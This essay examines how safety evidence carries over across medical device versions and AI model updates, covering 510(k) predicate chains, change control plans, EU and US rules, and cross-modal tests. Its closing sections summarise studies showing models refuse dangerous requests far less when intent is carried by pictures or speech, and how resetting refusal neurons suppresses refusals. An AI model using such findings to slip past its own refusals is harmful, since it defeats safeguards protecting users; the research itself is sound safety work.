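The hip implant changed only in design, but surgical mesh changed in use as well. Surgeons had long used synthetic mesh to strengthen the abdominal wall after a hernia. Makers later sold it for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop and press into the vagina. In 2002 the FDA cleared the first mesh made for this purpose, as substantially equivalent to earlier mesh.

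Surgeons often inserted the new products through the vagina, where the mesh could wear through the thin wall and cause pain, infection and bleeding. Good results in hernia patients could not show how often this would happen. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traced 61 mesh devices back to two that the FDA had cleared in 1985 and 1996. It found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 when they were cleared. Randomised trials appeared a median of five years after clearance.

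The FDA first warned about complications in 2008. In 2011 it said that it had received 1,503 reports of problems with mesh for prolapse over the previous three years, and that serious complications were not rare. In January 2016 it moved mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina into the highest risk class, which requires premarket approval. In April 2019, 17 years after the first clearance, it ordered the last two makers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

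The FDA now lists a change in the part of the body where a device is used among the changes that may create a new intended use. The mesh case is the best evidence for the strict position, because an early decision to treat prolapse as a new use would have forced makers to run trials first.

It also shows that a device can work well even if the earlier device it was compared to did not. The device cleared in 1996 was ProteGen, a sling that supports the urethra in women with urinary incontinence. Its maker, Boston Scientific, recalled it in 1999, but later slings that had relied on it for their own clearance stayed on sale. Some of these did well in clinical trials, and surgeons still use them. Patients were fortunate, because the trials took place after the slings were cleared.

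### Do recalled predicates lead to more recalls?

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues studied devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with the same class of recall. Devices whose predicates had such a recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one as devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

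The association is strong, but it does not prove that new devices inherit faults from old ones. Some types of device are inherently riskier than others. A fault in a ventilator is more likely to cause a serious recall than a fault in a thermometer, and the predicate for a ventilator is usually another ventilator. A recall may also come from a manufacturing error that the new device does not share. A recalled predicate is still a warning sign that is easy to check for, and it would be reasonable to ask the maker of the new device to show that it has removed the fault.

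An earlier study supports the critics less than it seems to. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls (71%) between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k), while 21 (19%) involved devices with premarket approval. But if about 98% of reviewed devices go through 510(k), as Shapiro reports, those devices had fewer high-risk recalls than their share would suggest. This does not show that 510(k) review works well, because the FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest devices, which we would expect to have high-risk recalls more often however well the agency reviewed them.

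Shapiro defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices. The FDA argues that it can partly rely on its earlier finding about the predicate, and that it asks for more evidence as the differences grow. This argument is convincing for a new kind of bedpan or a slightly different catheter, where a full trial would waste money and delay useful products. It is weaker for a device at the end of a long chain of predicates, because the earlier finding was itself a comparison. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) process for this reason, but the FDA kept it.

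In 2018 the FDA said it intended to publish a list of devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, apparently to encourage the use of newer ones. Kim points out that newer predicates do not necessarily make devices safer. They may even make a gradual decline in safety harder to notice, because each device has to match only a recent one.

### Chains of AI-enabled devices

By Kim's count, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled medical devices on the FDA's list (96%) came through the 510(k) route. The number authorised each year rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. Many of the devices have predicates that contain no AI. One is WRDensity, Whiterabbit.ai's AI program for assessing breast density in X-ray images, which the FDA cleared in 2020. Kim traces its predicates back through both AI and non-AI products to 1991, where the surviving records end. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine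 learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) reports that more than a third of the AI devices it examined had an immediate predicate without AI.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 of these devices and found that 60 had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that testing before sale missed problems that ordinary use soon revealed, though it does not show that the choice of predicate was the cause.

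Kim mainly objects that substantial equivalence does not suit machine learning at all. With a physical device, a similar design is good evidence of similar behaviour. Two catheters of the same width and material, for example, will carry fluid in much the same way. But a neural network's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, and two networks with the same design and training data can behave differently because they started from different random values.

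Kim cites an experiment with BERT, an early language model that developers often adapt to special fields such as medicine. Researchers repeatedly retrained it after resetting only its final layer to new random values, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points between runs. In another experiment, researchers trained four identical networks from scratch. The networks learned some of the same features, but other features appeared in only one network. Kim concludes that "the same technological characteristics" should never be grounds for finding two AI systems equivalent.

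Second, Kim says the 510(k) route has no testing requirements, and cites a finding that manufacturers disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of AI devices. Developers' own tests can also be misleading. A review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images found that 70 did worse on data from outside the sets used to develop them. Performance fell by 5% or less for about half of the systems, but by more than 20% for a few.

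Kim would prefer the FDA to create a separate centre for regulating medical AI. Another option is to treat AI systems like drugs, which doctors also use without fully understanding how they work. If AI systems must still be regulated as devices, Kim would require each one to perform at least as well as its predicate on recent data that its developer did not use in training.

The first part of Kim's argument is sound, but it rules out less than Kim suggests. The experiments show that a similar design does not guarantee similar behaviour, so descriptions of two machine learning systems cannot establish that they are equivalent. But the experiments do not rule out comparing how the systems behave. A developer that retrains a model several times can measure the results and discard the bad ones, and Kim's own proposal for a test on fresh data is a form of equivalence.

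Kim also overstates how little testing there is. The FDA says that it typically needs performance data and that very few notifications rely on descriptions alone. Both accounts can be partly right because these data usually come from the laboratory or stored records, not from trials in patients. A good test on stored images from several hospitals may be enough for software that measures breast density. Stored records would not be enough for an assistant that talks to patients, because the patients' replies depend on what the assistant has just told them.

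The fall in performance on outside data is the more serious problem for anyone extending a safety case, because even a measured equivalence may hold only for data like the test data. Two systems can perform equally well on one hospital's images but not on another's.

### Small losses across a family of models

AI developers release new versions far more often than device makers do, and they often compare each version with the one before, as Google did for the content safety of Gemini 3 Flash. One such comparison is useful, but a long series of them can hide a large decline, because each version can be slightly worse than the last and still be judged "similar".

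Suppose a voice assistant refuses 98% of dangerous requests in its developer's first full assessment. The developer then accepts any new release whose refusal rate is no more than one percentage point below that of the previous release.

| Release | Dangerous requests refused | Loss against previous release (points) | Loss against first release (points) | Harmful answers per 1,000 dangerous requests |
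|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | – | – | 20 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 28 |
| 3 | 96.5% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 35 |
| 4 | 95.6% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 44 |
| 5 | 94.8% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 52 |

Every release passes, but the fifth gives 2.6 times as many harmful answers as the first. In general, if the first release refuses a share *r* of dangerous requests and each later release may refuse a share up to *m* lower than the one before, release *n* can pass with a share as low as *r* − (*n* − 1)*m*. If the developer instead compares every release with the first, the minimum stays at *r* − *m*, and release 3 in the table fails.

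Refusals can decline over successive releases because developers are often under pressure to reduce them, for example from users who complain that the assistant refuses harmless requests. Training that reduces those refusals may also weaken the necessary ones. If refusals instead went up and down at random from one release to the next, gains would offset many of the losses.

A fixed reference also makes a decline easier to detect. With 1,000 test requests per release, the difference between releases 1 and 2 has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A loss of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, so a developer that looks only for statistically significant losses would probably miss each one in the table. The total loss of 3.2 points between releases 1 and 5 is almost four times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

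The reference should be a model that has passed a full assessment, because matching an ancestor is little evidence of safety if nobody has shown that the ancestor was safe, as with the metal hip. The European Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models generally requires this too. The developer should also keep the reference model runnable, not just keep its old scores. Attackers find new ways round refusals, so testers need new tests, and they must run those tests on both models to learn whether a new release does worse than the reference.

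If a later release turns out to be safer, the developer can fully assess it and make it the new reference. The developer should not replace the reference with a less safe model just because it is newer. If the new tests show that the reference now gives too many harmful answers, matching it is no longer enough.

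## Agreeing changes and their tests in advance

Even when a developer compares each release with a fixed reference, it can still decide after the test how large a loss to accept. Suppose the text version of an assistant refuses 97% of dangerous requests and the new voice version refuses 94%. A team that hopes to launch next week can easily persuade itself that three points do not matter. If the team had written down beforehand that it would accept a loss of at most two points, the same result would stop the launch.

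The fourth position builds on this. The developer lists the changes it expects to make and the test each must pass, and a regulator reviews the list along with the original product. The developer can then make any listed change that passes its test without asking the regulator again.

### The FDA's change control plans

US law has allowed device makers to agree changes and their tests in advance since December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA replaced it with a new version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts and kinds of example in the new version. A plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or other application.

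The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or the software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and sets the pass marks and statistical tests in advance. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the latest version, so that a series of small losses cannot go unnoticed. The maker also checks that the change has not damaged anything it was meant to leave alone. If a new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release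 that version. The maker may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A patient monitor might be safe with either a slower alarm or a less sensitive sensor but unsafe with both.

The maker has to follow the plan exactly. In one of the FDA's examples, the plan for a program that recommends ventilator settings lets the maker retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The maker does so, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. It then needs a new application, even though the plan covered the change itself. A maker that released the change without one would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

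### A skin program and a new kind of camera

Another of the FDA's examples is closer to a change of modality. A program analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care staff make a diagnosis, and its maker has tested it with one camera. The maker's plan allows the program to be used with other smartphones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the program still performs well enough. The maker tests two more phones, finds performance statistically equivalent to the original, updates the instructions and releases the change.

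The same plan does not let the maker add a thermal camera, which was not in it. It also does not cover a version that would tell patients whether to see a dermatologist. According to the FDA, this version would introduce many new risks. For instance, a patient may stay at home after a reassuring result that a doctor might have doubted and checked by examining the skin again.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA sorted changes to medical AI into changes to performance, inputs and intended use. Its current guidance keeps the first two groups but narrows the third. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within the same diseases and patients. For example, a plan may include improving the device for a subgroup of those patients on whom the maker previously had too little data.

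A new input modality seems to count as a change to the inputs, but the FDA accepts some input changes more readily than others. A new source of the same kind of signal, such as another brand of scanner, fits easily into a plan. For new kinds of input, the FDA mentions only "limited" changes, such as adding the patient's age. The thermal camera needed a new application because the maker had not listed it in its plan, so the example doesn't show whether a plan could have included one.

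Speech is just as hard to place. If a separate program turns speech into text, the developer could argue that the assistant still receives text, just from a new source. That argument is weak because the transcript can contain mishearings and leaves out the caller's tone. A model that takes in sound directly clearly has a new kind of input. Spoken answers are outputs, but they may change how well users understand the assistant. Speech can also bring in new users, such as children too young to type. A new modality may therefore belong to all three of the 2019 groups, and a developer that files it only under "inputs" may overlook the other two.

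### A lung program that gained new inputs

One company has published the results of a change it made under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The version the FDA authorised in 2024 uses only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the program uses version 1.

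The maker, IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Its plan had set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program detected (of 83) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to 9.1) |
| Other patients whom it correctly cleared (of 217) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to 3.7) |

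Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. It gave three more correct answers in each group, which could be chance. But the result is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse on these patients, since the two versions agreed on about 97% of them.

The 10-point margin was generous. A program whose detection rate falls from 41% of patients to 31% misses about a quarter of the people it used to find. Even when a maker fixes its margin in advance, someone has to check that it is strict enough.

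Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, because differences between patients cannot distort it. However, the patients came from two American centres and from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so the test provides little evidence about newer scanners or other hospitals. If IMVARIA keeps choosing new versions by their results on these 300 people, it will gradually tailor the program to them. It would be worth having outside researchers check for that problem with fresh data, because IMVARIA's own staff helped write the study.

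Adding three numbers is a much smaller change than adding speech, and Fibresolve's fallback makes the change even safer. A voice assistant in an app could also switch to text when it cannot understand the user, but one on a clinic's telephone line would have to pass the caller to a person.

### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems for choosing job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification" to the system.

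*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains when a modification is substantial. Under Article 3(23), it is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Article 43(4) confirms that changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are exempt if the provider set them out in the first assessment and documented them. When a new assessment is needed, EU product guidance lets a company keep its old tests for anything the modification does not affect.

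The exemption gives providers a reason to describe their future changes broadly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail they must give. A plan to "add further modalities" would cover almost any change without setting a test for it. The FDA requires specific changes, each with its own pass mark. This approach is much safer, and European regulators could adopt it in guidance without changing the Act.

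Article 25 covers changes made by someone other than the original provider. In one of CERRE's examples, a shop chain buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The chain then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the chain the system's legal provider. A company can also become the legal provider by giving a high-risk purpose to a general assistant that was not high-risk.

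A clinic whose telephone assistant decides which callers reach a nurse first might become the assistant's provider, because the Act's high-risk uses include emergency patient triage. The developer would normally have to give the clinic information and technical access for the new assessment, but not if it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that another part of Article 25, on suppliers of components, has no such exception, so the developer's duties are uncertain.

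General assistants fit this scheme badly because most have never had a conformity assessment in which a change could have been foreseen. Added autonomy makes the scheme harder to apply. CERRE gives the example of a developer that enables a general assistant to plan and use outside tools. Once a company has connected the assistant to its internal systems, the assistant might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job applicants, as one step in a broader task. Article 25 places responsibility on a person who changed the system's purpose, but in this case nobody decided to change it. CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on who should be responsible but does not propose an answer.

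The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. This threshold is easy to check but is a poor guide to safety, since a modification far below it can still weaken a model's refusals. The Commission's research centre has worked on a measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, which would be more relevant.

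The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. CERRE reported in June that lawmakers had agreed to postpone them to late 2027 or 2028, depending on the system. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU adopted the delay in July and that medical devices have until August 2028. A separate proposal from December 2025 would add change control plans to EU device law, but lawmakers are still negotiating it.

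### When frontier developers have to reassess a model

A change control plan lists changes that need no new review. The safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice instead calls for developers of the most advanced models to list, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold.

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this case. These grounds include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in what the model can do or tends to do (for example, after further training or access to new tools), and a material change in how people use it or build it into other systems. They also include serious incidents, even if they involve another developer's similar model, and evidence that the original tests no longer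 predict how the model behaves in real use.

When a developer changes a model on purpose, it must complete the full risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed model on the market, though it need not repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. For other triggers, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do both.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, similarly calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model means that existing reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and adding significant new features. Speech could count as such a feature, but OpenAI decides whether it does.

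California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies. Outsiders can then criticise a lax definition, but the law does not set a test or a pass mark.

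These rules specify when to reassess a model but leave the developer to decide what result would be good enough. The Code comes closest to a change plan. Developers who follow it describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ and which new safeguards they plan. They could add a test and a pass mark for each expected change. This would take little extra work, because they have to design the tests eventually. The AI Office could also object to a weak test before anyone knew the result.

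The two approaches would treat the changes to the telephone assistant differently.

| Change | Could an FDA-style plan cover it? | Would Measure 7.6 require an update first? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining to reduce needless refusals | Yes, with a limit on how far necessary refusals may fall | Only if it materially undermines the case on systemic risk |
| Speech input in the app | Perhaps, as a limited new kind of input | Only if it opens new routes to large-scale harm |
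| Access to an appointment book | Perhaps, if the intended use already included booking | Unlikely, since the tool adds little systemic risk |
| Answering a clinic's calls | No, because the users and purpose are new | Unlikely, because the Code covers large-scale harms |

The change most likely to hurt an individual caller is therefore one that the Code hardly touches.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

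A good change control plan lets the maker release updates quickly, because the regulator has done its work before the update is ready. It is also hard to game if the regulator has checked the pass marks and kept the list of changes specific. Both advantages depend on whether the maker can predict what it will change.

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, argue that makers of innovative AI often cannot agree changes and their tests in advance. They add that the freedom a plan gives in practice depends on what the regulator will accept. They also mention medical assistants that look up answers in research databases. Such an assistant's advice may change because someone has published a new study, even though its maker has changed nothing.

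A planned change can also have effects that the plan doesn't cover. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application before it can advertise this ability, because the plan included no test for it. Retraining a general model can also have unplanned effects, some of them unwelcome.

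The effect may also appear in another company's product. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first program's maker updates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second program now receives scores that differ from those it was tested with. Its alarms may get worse, although its maker has not changed it and the update passed every test. A plan for a telephone assistant should therefore include tests of the systems connected to it, such as the clinic's appointment software.

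Broader plans would catch more of these cases, but their tests would be less specific. It is better to keep the plan narrow and send everything else to a new review. CERRE also suggests regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It warns about the cost of this check and wants routine updates to stay exempt. Its corporate members, which include Apple and Microsoft, presumably share this view. However, a yearly comparison with the first assessed version would not cost much if the developer has kept that version and its tests.

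### Staged release and monitoring

The developer also needs a way to catch problems the plan didn't foresee before they affect many people. One way is a staged release, in which the developer first gives the change to a few users and extends access only if nothing goes wrong. The European Commission's Code lists staged release as an example of a safety measure. It also calls for developers to run quick tests at set points, which may include a rise in the number of users or a new ability to act.

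The size of each stage limits what the developer can learn from it. Suppose the telephone assistant gives dangerously wrong advice in 1 call out of 2,000. In a first stage of 1,000 calls, the chance of seeing no such case is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. After 10,000 calls, it is below 1%. These figures assume that every error is recognised, which would require nurses to listen to all the calls. If they listened to only a random tenth, the clinic would need ten times as many calls to learn as much.

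Waiting for complaints would work much worse. A caller who has been wrongly told not to worry may never find out, and someone who gets help building a bomb will not report it. Similarly, *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after sale, points out that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture a gradual decline in a program's accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event. The developer has to look for it by regularly checking a sample of results.

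A developer should also decide in advance what it will do if it finds a problem. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for returning a device to its previous version. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restore the previous version in minutes. But a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so staged release has to come before it publishes them. The Code mentions initially withholding the weights as one form of staged access.

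In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose connecting this monitoring to the safety case. Developers would attach measurable indicators to the claims in the safety case and set a threshold for each indicator. If an indicator crossed its threshold, software would mark the claim and everything that depends on it for review. For the telephone assistant, one indicator could be the share of urgent calls that reach a nurse within two minutes. If it fell below 99%, the clinic would know at once which part of the safety case was in doubt.

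This would prevent a safety case from going out of date unnoticed, as documents written for a launch often do. It works best for frequent and visible failures. A claim that the assistant cannot help with a biological weapon has no comparable indicator, because even one failure would be unacceptable and might leave no trace in the records. The developer has to test such claims before release, and monitoring can only add to the evidence.

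## Does safe behaviour in text carry over to images and speech?

Monitoring can reveal faults after release, but a developer that adds speech or vision has to decide beforehand how far to trust its text results. The first factual question that divides the four positions is whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in writing also refuses it when it is spoken or shown in an image. Carrying the evidence over is reasonable if it does, and starting again is reasonable if the model's behaviour in text is a poor guide to its behaviour in speech and images. Bridging evidence and change control plans are intermediate positions, since both assume that refusals mostly carry over and that someone can predict where they might not.

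### How a model gains a second modality

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, represents each one as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. To add vision, a developer can attach an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and train a connector that converts those lists into the form the language model uses. The model then processes the picture much as it processes text. With this design, developers have usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests before adding vision, using only text.

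The alternative is joint training, in which one network learns from text, pictures and sound together. According to the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained GPT-4o this way, so a single network handles all its inputs and outputs. Speech systems can also use a simpler design, in which the language model receives only a transcript.

Refusals should carry over in all these designs if they depend on what a request means. The model has to represent a picture of a bomb somewhat as it represents the word "bomb", or it could not answer questions about the picture. But if nearly all the examples in refusal training are written, the model may learn to refuse only when its internal numbers resemble those produced by written requests. A picture of a bomb may produce numbers close enough to those for the word that the model can name the object, but too different to trigger a refusal.

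### Written tests read aloud

The GPT-4o tests from 2024 are early evidence that refusals carry over from text to speech. OpenAI used a speech synthesiser to read its written safety tests aloud to the model, then scored transcripts of the spoken replies with the classifier it used for text. The share of replies that were "not unsafe" was 0.99 in text and 1.0 in speech, and the share that avoided a needless refusal was 0.89 in text and 0.91 in speech. OpenAI also tried 27 English voices from speakers in many countries and found no overall difference in safety behaviour.

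OpenAI names three limits of this method. The synthesiser can garble some inputs, such as equations and computer code, so an apparent mistake by the model may be the synthesiser's. Synthetic speech may also differ from users' real speech, which varies in intonation and comes with background noise and people talking over one another. And a transcript of the reply doesn't show problems with the sound itself, such as a voice the model is not supposed to use.

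OpenAI's testers saw safety weaken when the audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, or when someone interrupted the model. The company called this evidence anecdotal and gave no rates. Such weakening matters for a clinic's telephone line, where bad audio and interruptions are normal. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's medical knowledge only in text, and said more work was needed to learn whether those scores carried over to speech as the refusals had.

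*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) points out that when a test consists of written prompts read aloud, a model may pass by in effect transcribing the words and treating them as text. The GPT-4o scores are therefore good evidence that the model still refuses when the same dangerous words are spoken, but they don't show how it handles dangers that the words don't reveal.

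More recent tests of speech support the same reading. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight model variants the same requests as text, as clear speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. When the harmful requests were plain, the models refused them about as often in speech as in text, though deliberate attempts to get round refusals often succeed in both forms. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, rejecting 92.1% of requests in clear speech and 82.5% in English text. The direction of the difference varies between models. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi4 gave somewhat more toxic replies to spoken prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to typed ones.

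Privacy is the exception. Wang and colleagues asked the models to repeat, format, check or save account numbers, identity numbers and similar credentials, and counted any reply that disclosed them as a leak. Gemini 3 Pro leaked them in 24% of typed cases and 78% of clearly spoken ones. For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 69% to 90%. This standard is strict, since a clinic's assistant might properly read a patient's number back to check it, but it was the same for text and speech, so it cannot explain why the two Gemini models leaked so much more often in speech. The study's open models, whose weights anyone can download, leaked slightly less in speech than in text.

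A developer that measured only refusals of dangerous requests would have missed this. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) likewise finds that the type of harm matters in spoken requests. Most of the models it tested gave unsafe answers less often than average when the harm was physical or financial, and tended to give them more often when it was psychological or involved privacy. Callers to a clinic are likely to raise both psychological and privacy issues.

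### Dangerous requests with pictures

The results for pictures are worse. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models 972 dangerous requests, each in a text-only version and a version that combined text with a picture.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with a picture | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
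| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The average fall for the four open models was about 32 points. Two of them, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than half the requests even in text, but without them the average fall is still about 30 points. The closed models, which their developers run on their own servers, did little better. GPT-5.4-mini failed to refuse 165 of the typed requests and 418 of the requests with pictures, about two and a half times as many.

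A picture could make a request vaguer, in which case answering it might be harmless. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the two versions of each dangerous request had the same intent. The two models found the same intent in 97% and 98% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini sort the answers the open models gave when they did not refuse. Depending on the model, 83% to 98% of these answers at least partly addressed the dangerous request, so the open models had usually interpreted it correctly.

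These checks make it unlikely that a change of meaning explains the gap, but the two judges were among the models tested, and the "partly addressed" category is broad. Only a quarter of LLaVA-NeXT's answers addressed the request fully, so a fall in refusals doesn't mean an equal rise in useful help for a dangerous person.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal rates fell much less in newer models when the dangerous request stayed in the text. For 472 harmful requests, they varied the text and the picture separately. In one condition, the model received the full typed request with a harmful picture. In another, it received the picture with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. The table gives refusal rates for seven of their ten models.

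| Model | How it gained vision | Dangerous text alone | Dangerous text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attached encoder | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Attached encoder | 97.0% | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Attached encoder | 92.3% | 91.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Joint training | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Joint training | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.4% |
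| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | Joint training | 98.5% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Joint training | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% |

For most of these models, adding a harmful picture to a dangerous typed request hardly changed the refusal rate, but removing the danger from the text usually did. Refusals by Qwen2.5-VL, which appears in both studies, fell by 14 points when Li and colleagues left the typed request intact and by 32 points with Zhang and colleagues' mixed prompts. The comparison is rough because the requests and the judges differ. Li and colleagues also chose requests that models consistently refuse in text, so their results may not hold for borderline requests.

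The models in the table refused more often when the picture contained words describing the danger than when it was a photograph or drawing of it, even though the typed instruction was equally neutral. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89% of the pictures of words and 58% of the photographs and drawings. Models seem to treat words they read in a picture much as they treat typed text.

A request can also be dangerous only because of how its text and image combine. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" and includes a picture of a gun. The model correctly identifies a firearm but still gives the tips. Xiao and colleagues call this failure cross-modal safety drift. In their pilot experiment, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed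 the danger, but only 53.3% were safe when the picture did.

They then read 200 of these failures by one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to have missed the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous object or scene but did not treat it as a safety matter. Better vision would help with the first group but not necessarily with the second, so a developer can't infer that a model will behave more safely because it scores higher on describing pictures.

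### Why the refusal does not trigger

Zhang and colleagues also examined the four open models from the inside. At one layer of each model, they averaged the lists of numbers for dangerous typed requests that the model had refused, subtracted the average for harmless typed requests, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. The result, *d*, is the direction in which a refused request differs from an ordinary one. An input's position along it is

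*s* = (*e* − *μ*) · *d*

where *e* is the input's own list of numbers and *μ* is the average for harmless inputs of the same kind. The model tends to refuse once *s* exceeds a threshold *τ*. To estimate *τ*, they took 20 harmless inputs, added larger and larger multiples of *d* until the model refused each one, and used the median. They did this separately for text and for text with pictures.

Suppose the threshold *τ* is 5. A dangerous typed request might have an *s* of 7, and the same request with a picture an *s* of only 3, which is below the threshold. Such drops were common. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of dangerous typed requests were past the threshold, but only 43% of those with pictures were. In Llama, the shares were 89% and 52%.

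A correlation like this would not prove that the position along *d* causes refusals, so Zhang and colleagues moved 50 harmless requests with pictures along *d* by the threshold amount. The models then refused between 68% and 92% of them. Moving the requests equally far in the opposite direction, or at right angles to *d*, produced refusals in at most 18%. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when there is a picture, but dangerous pictures often fail to trigger it. Further training that moved dangerous inputs past the threshold raised refusals with pictures to an average of 99% and reduced general usefulness by less than 2%. Developers can therefore repair this gap, at least in models of this kind.

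Li and colleagues looked for the individual neurons (single numbers in a model's calculations) responsible for refusals. They searched about a million candidates per model and found between 48 and 130 that mattered for refusing typed requests. Resetting these to their usual values for harmless requests cut refusals of dangerous typed requests by 43 points on average and refusals of harmful pictures with neutral text by 20 points. When they repeated the search with pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and resetting those had no consistent effect on refusals of new pictures.

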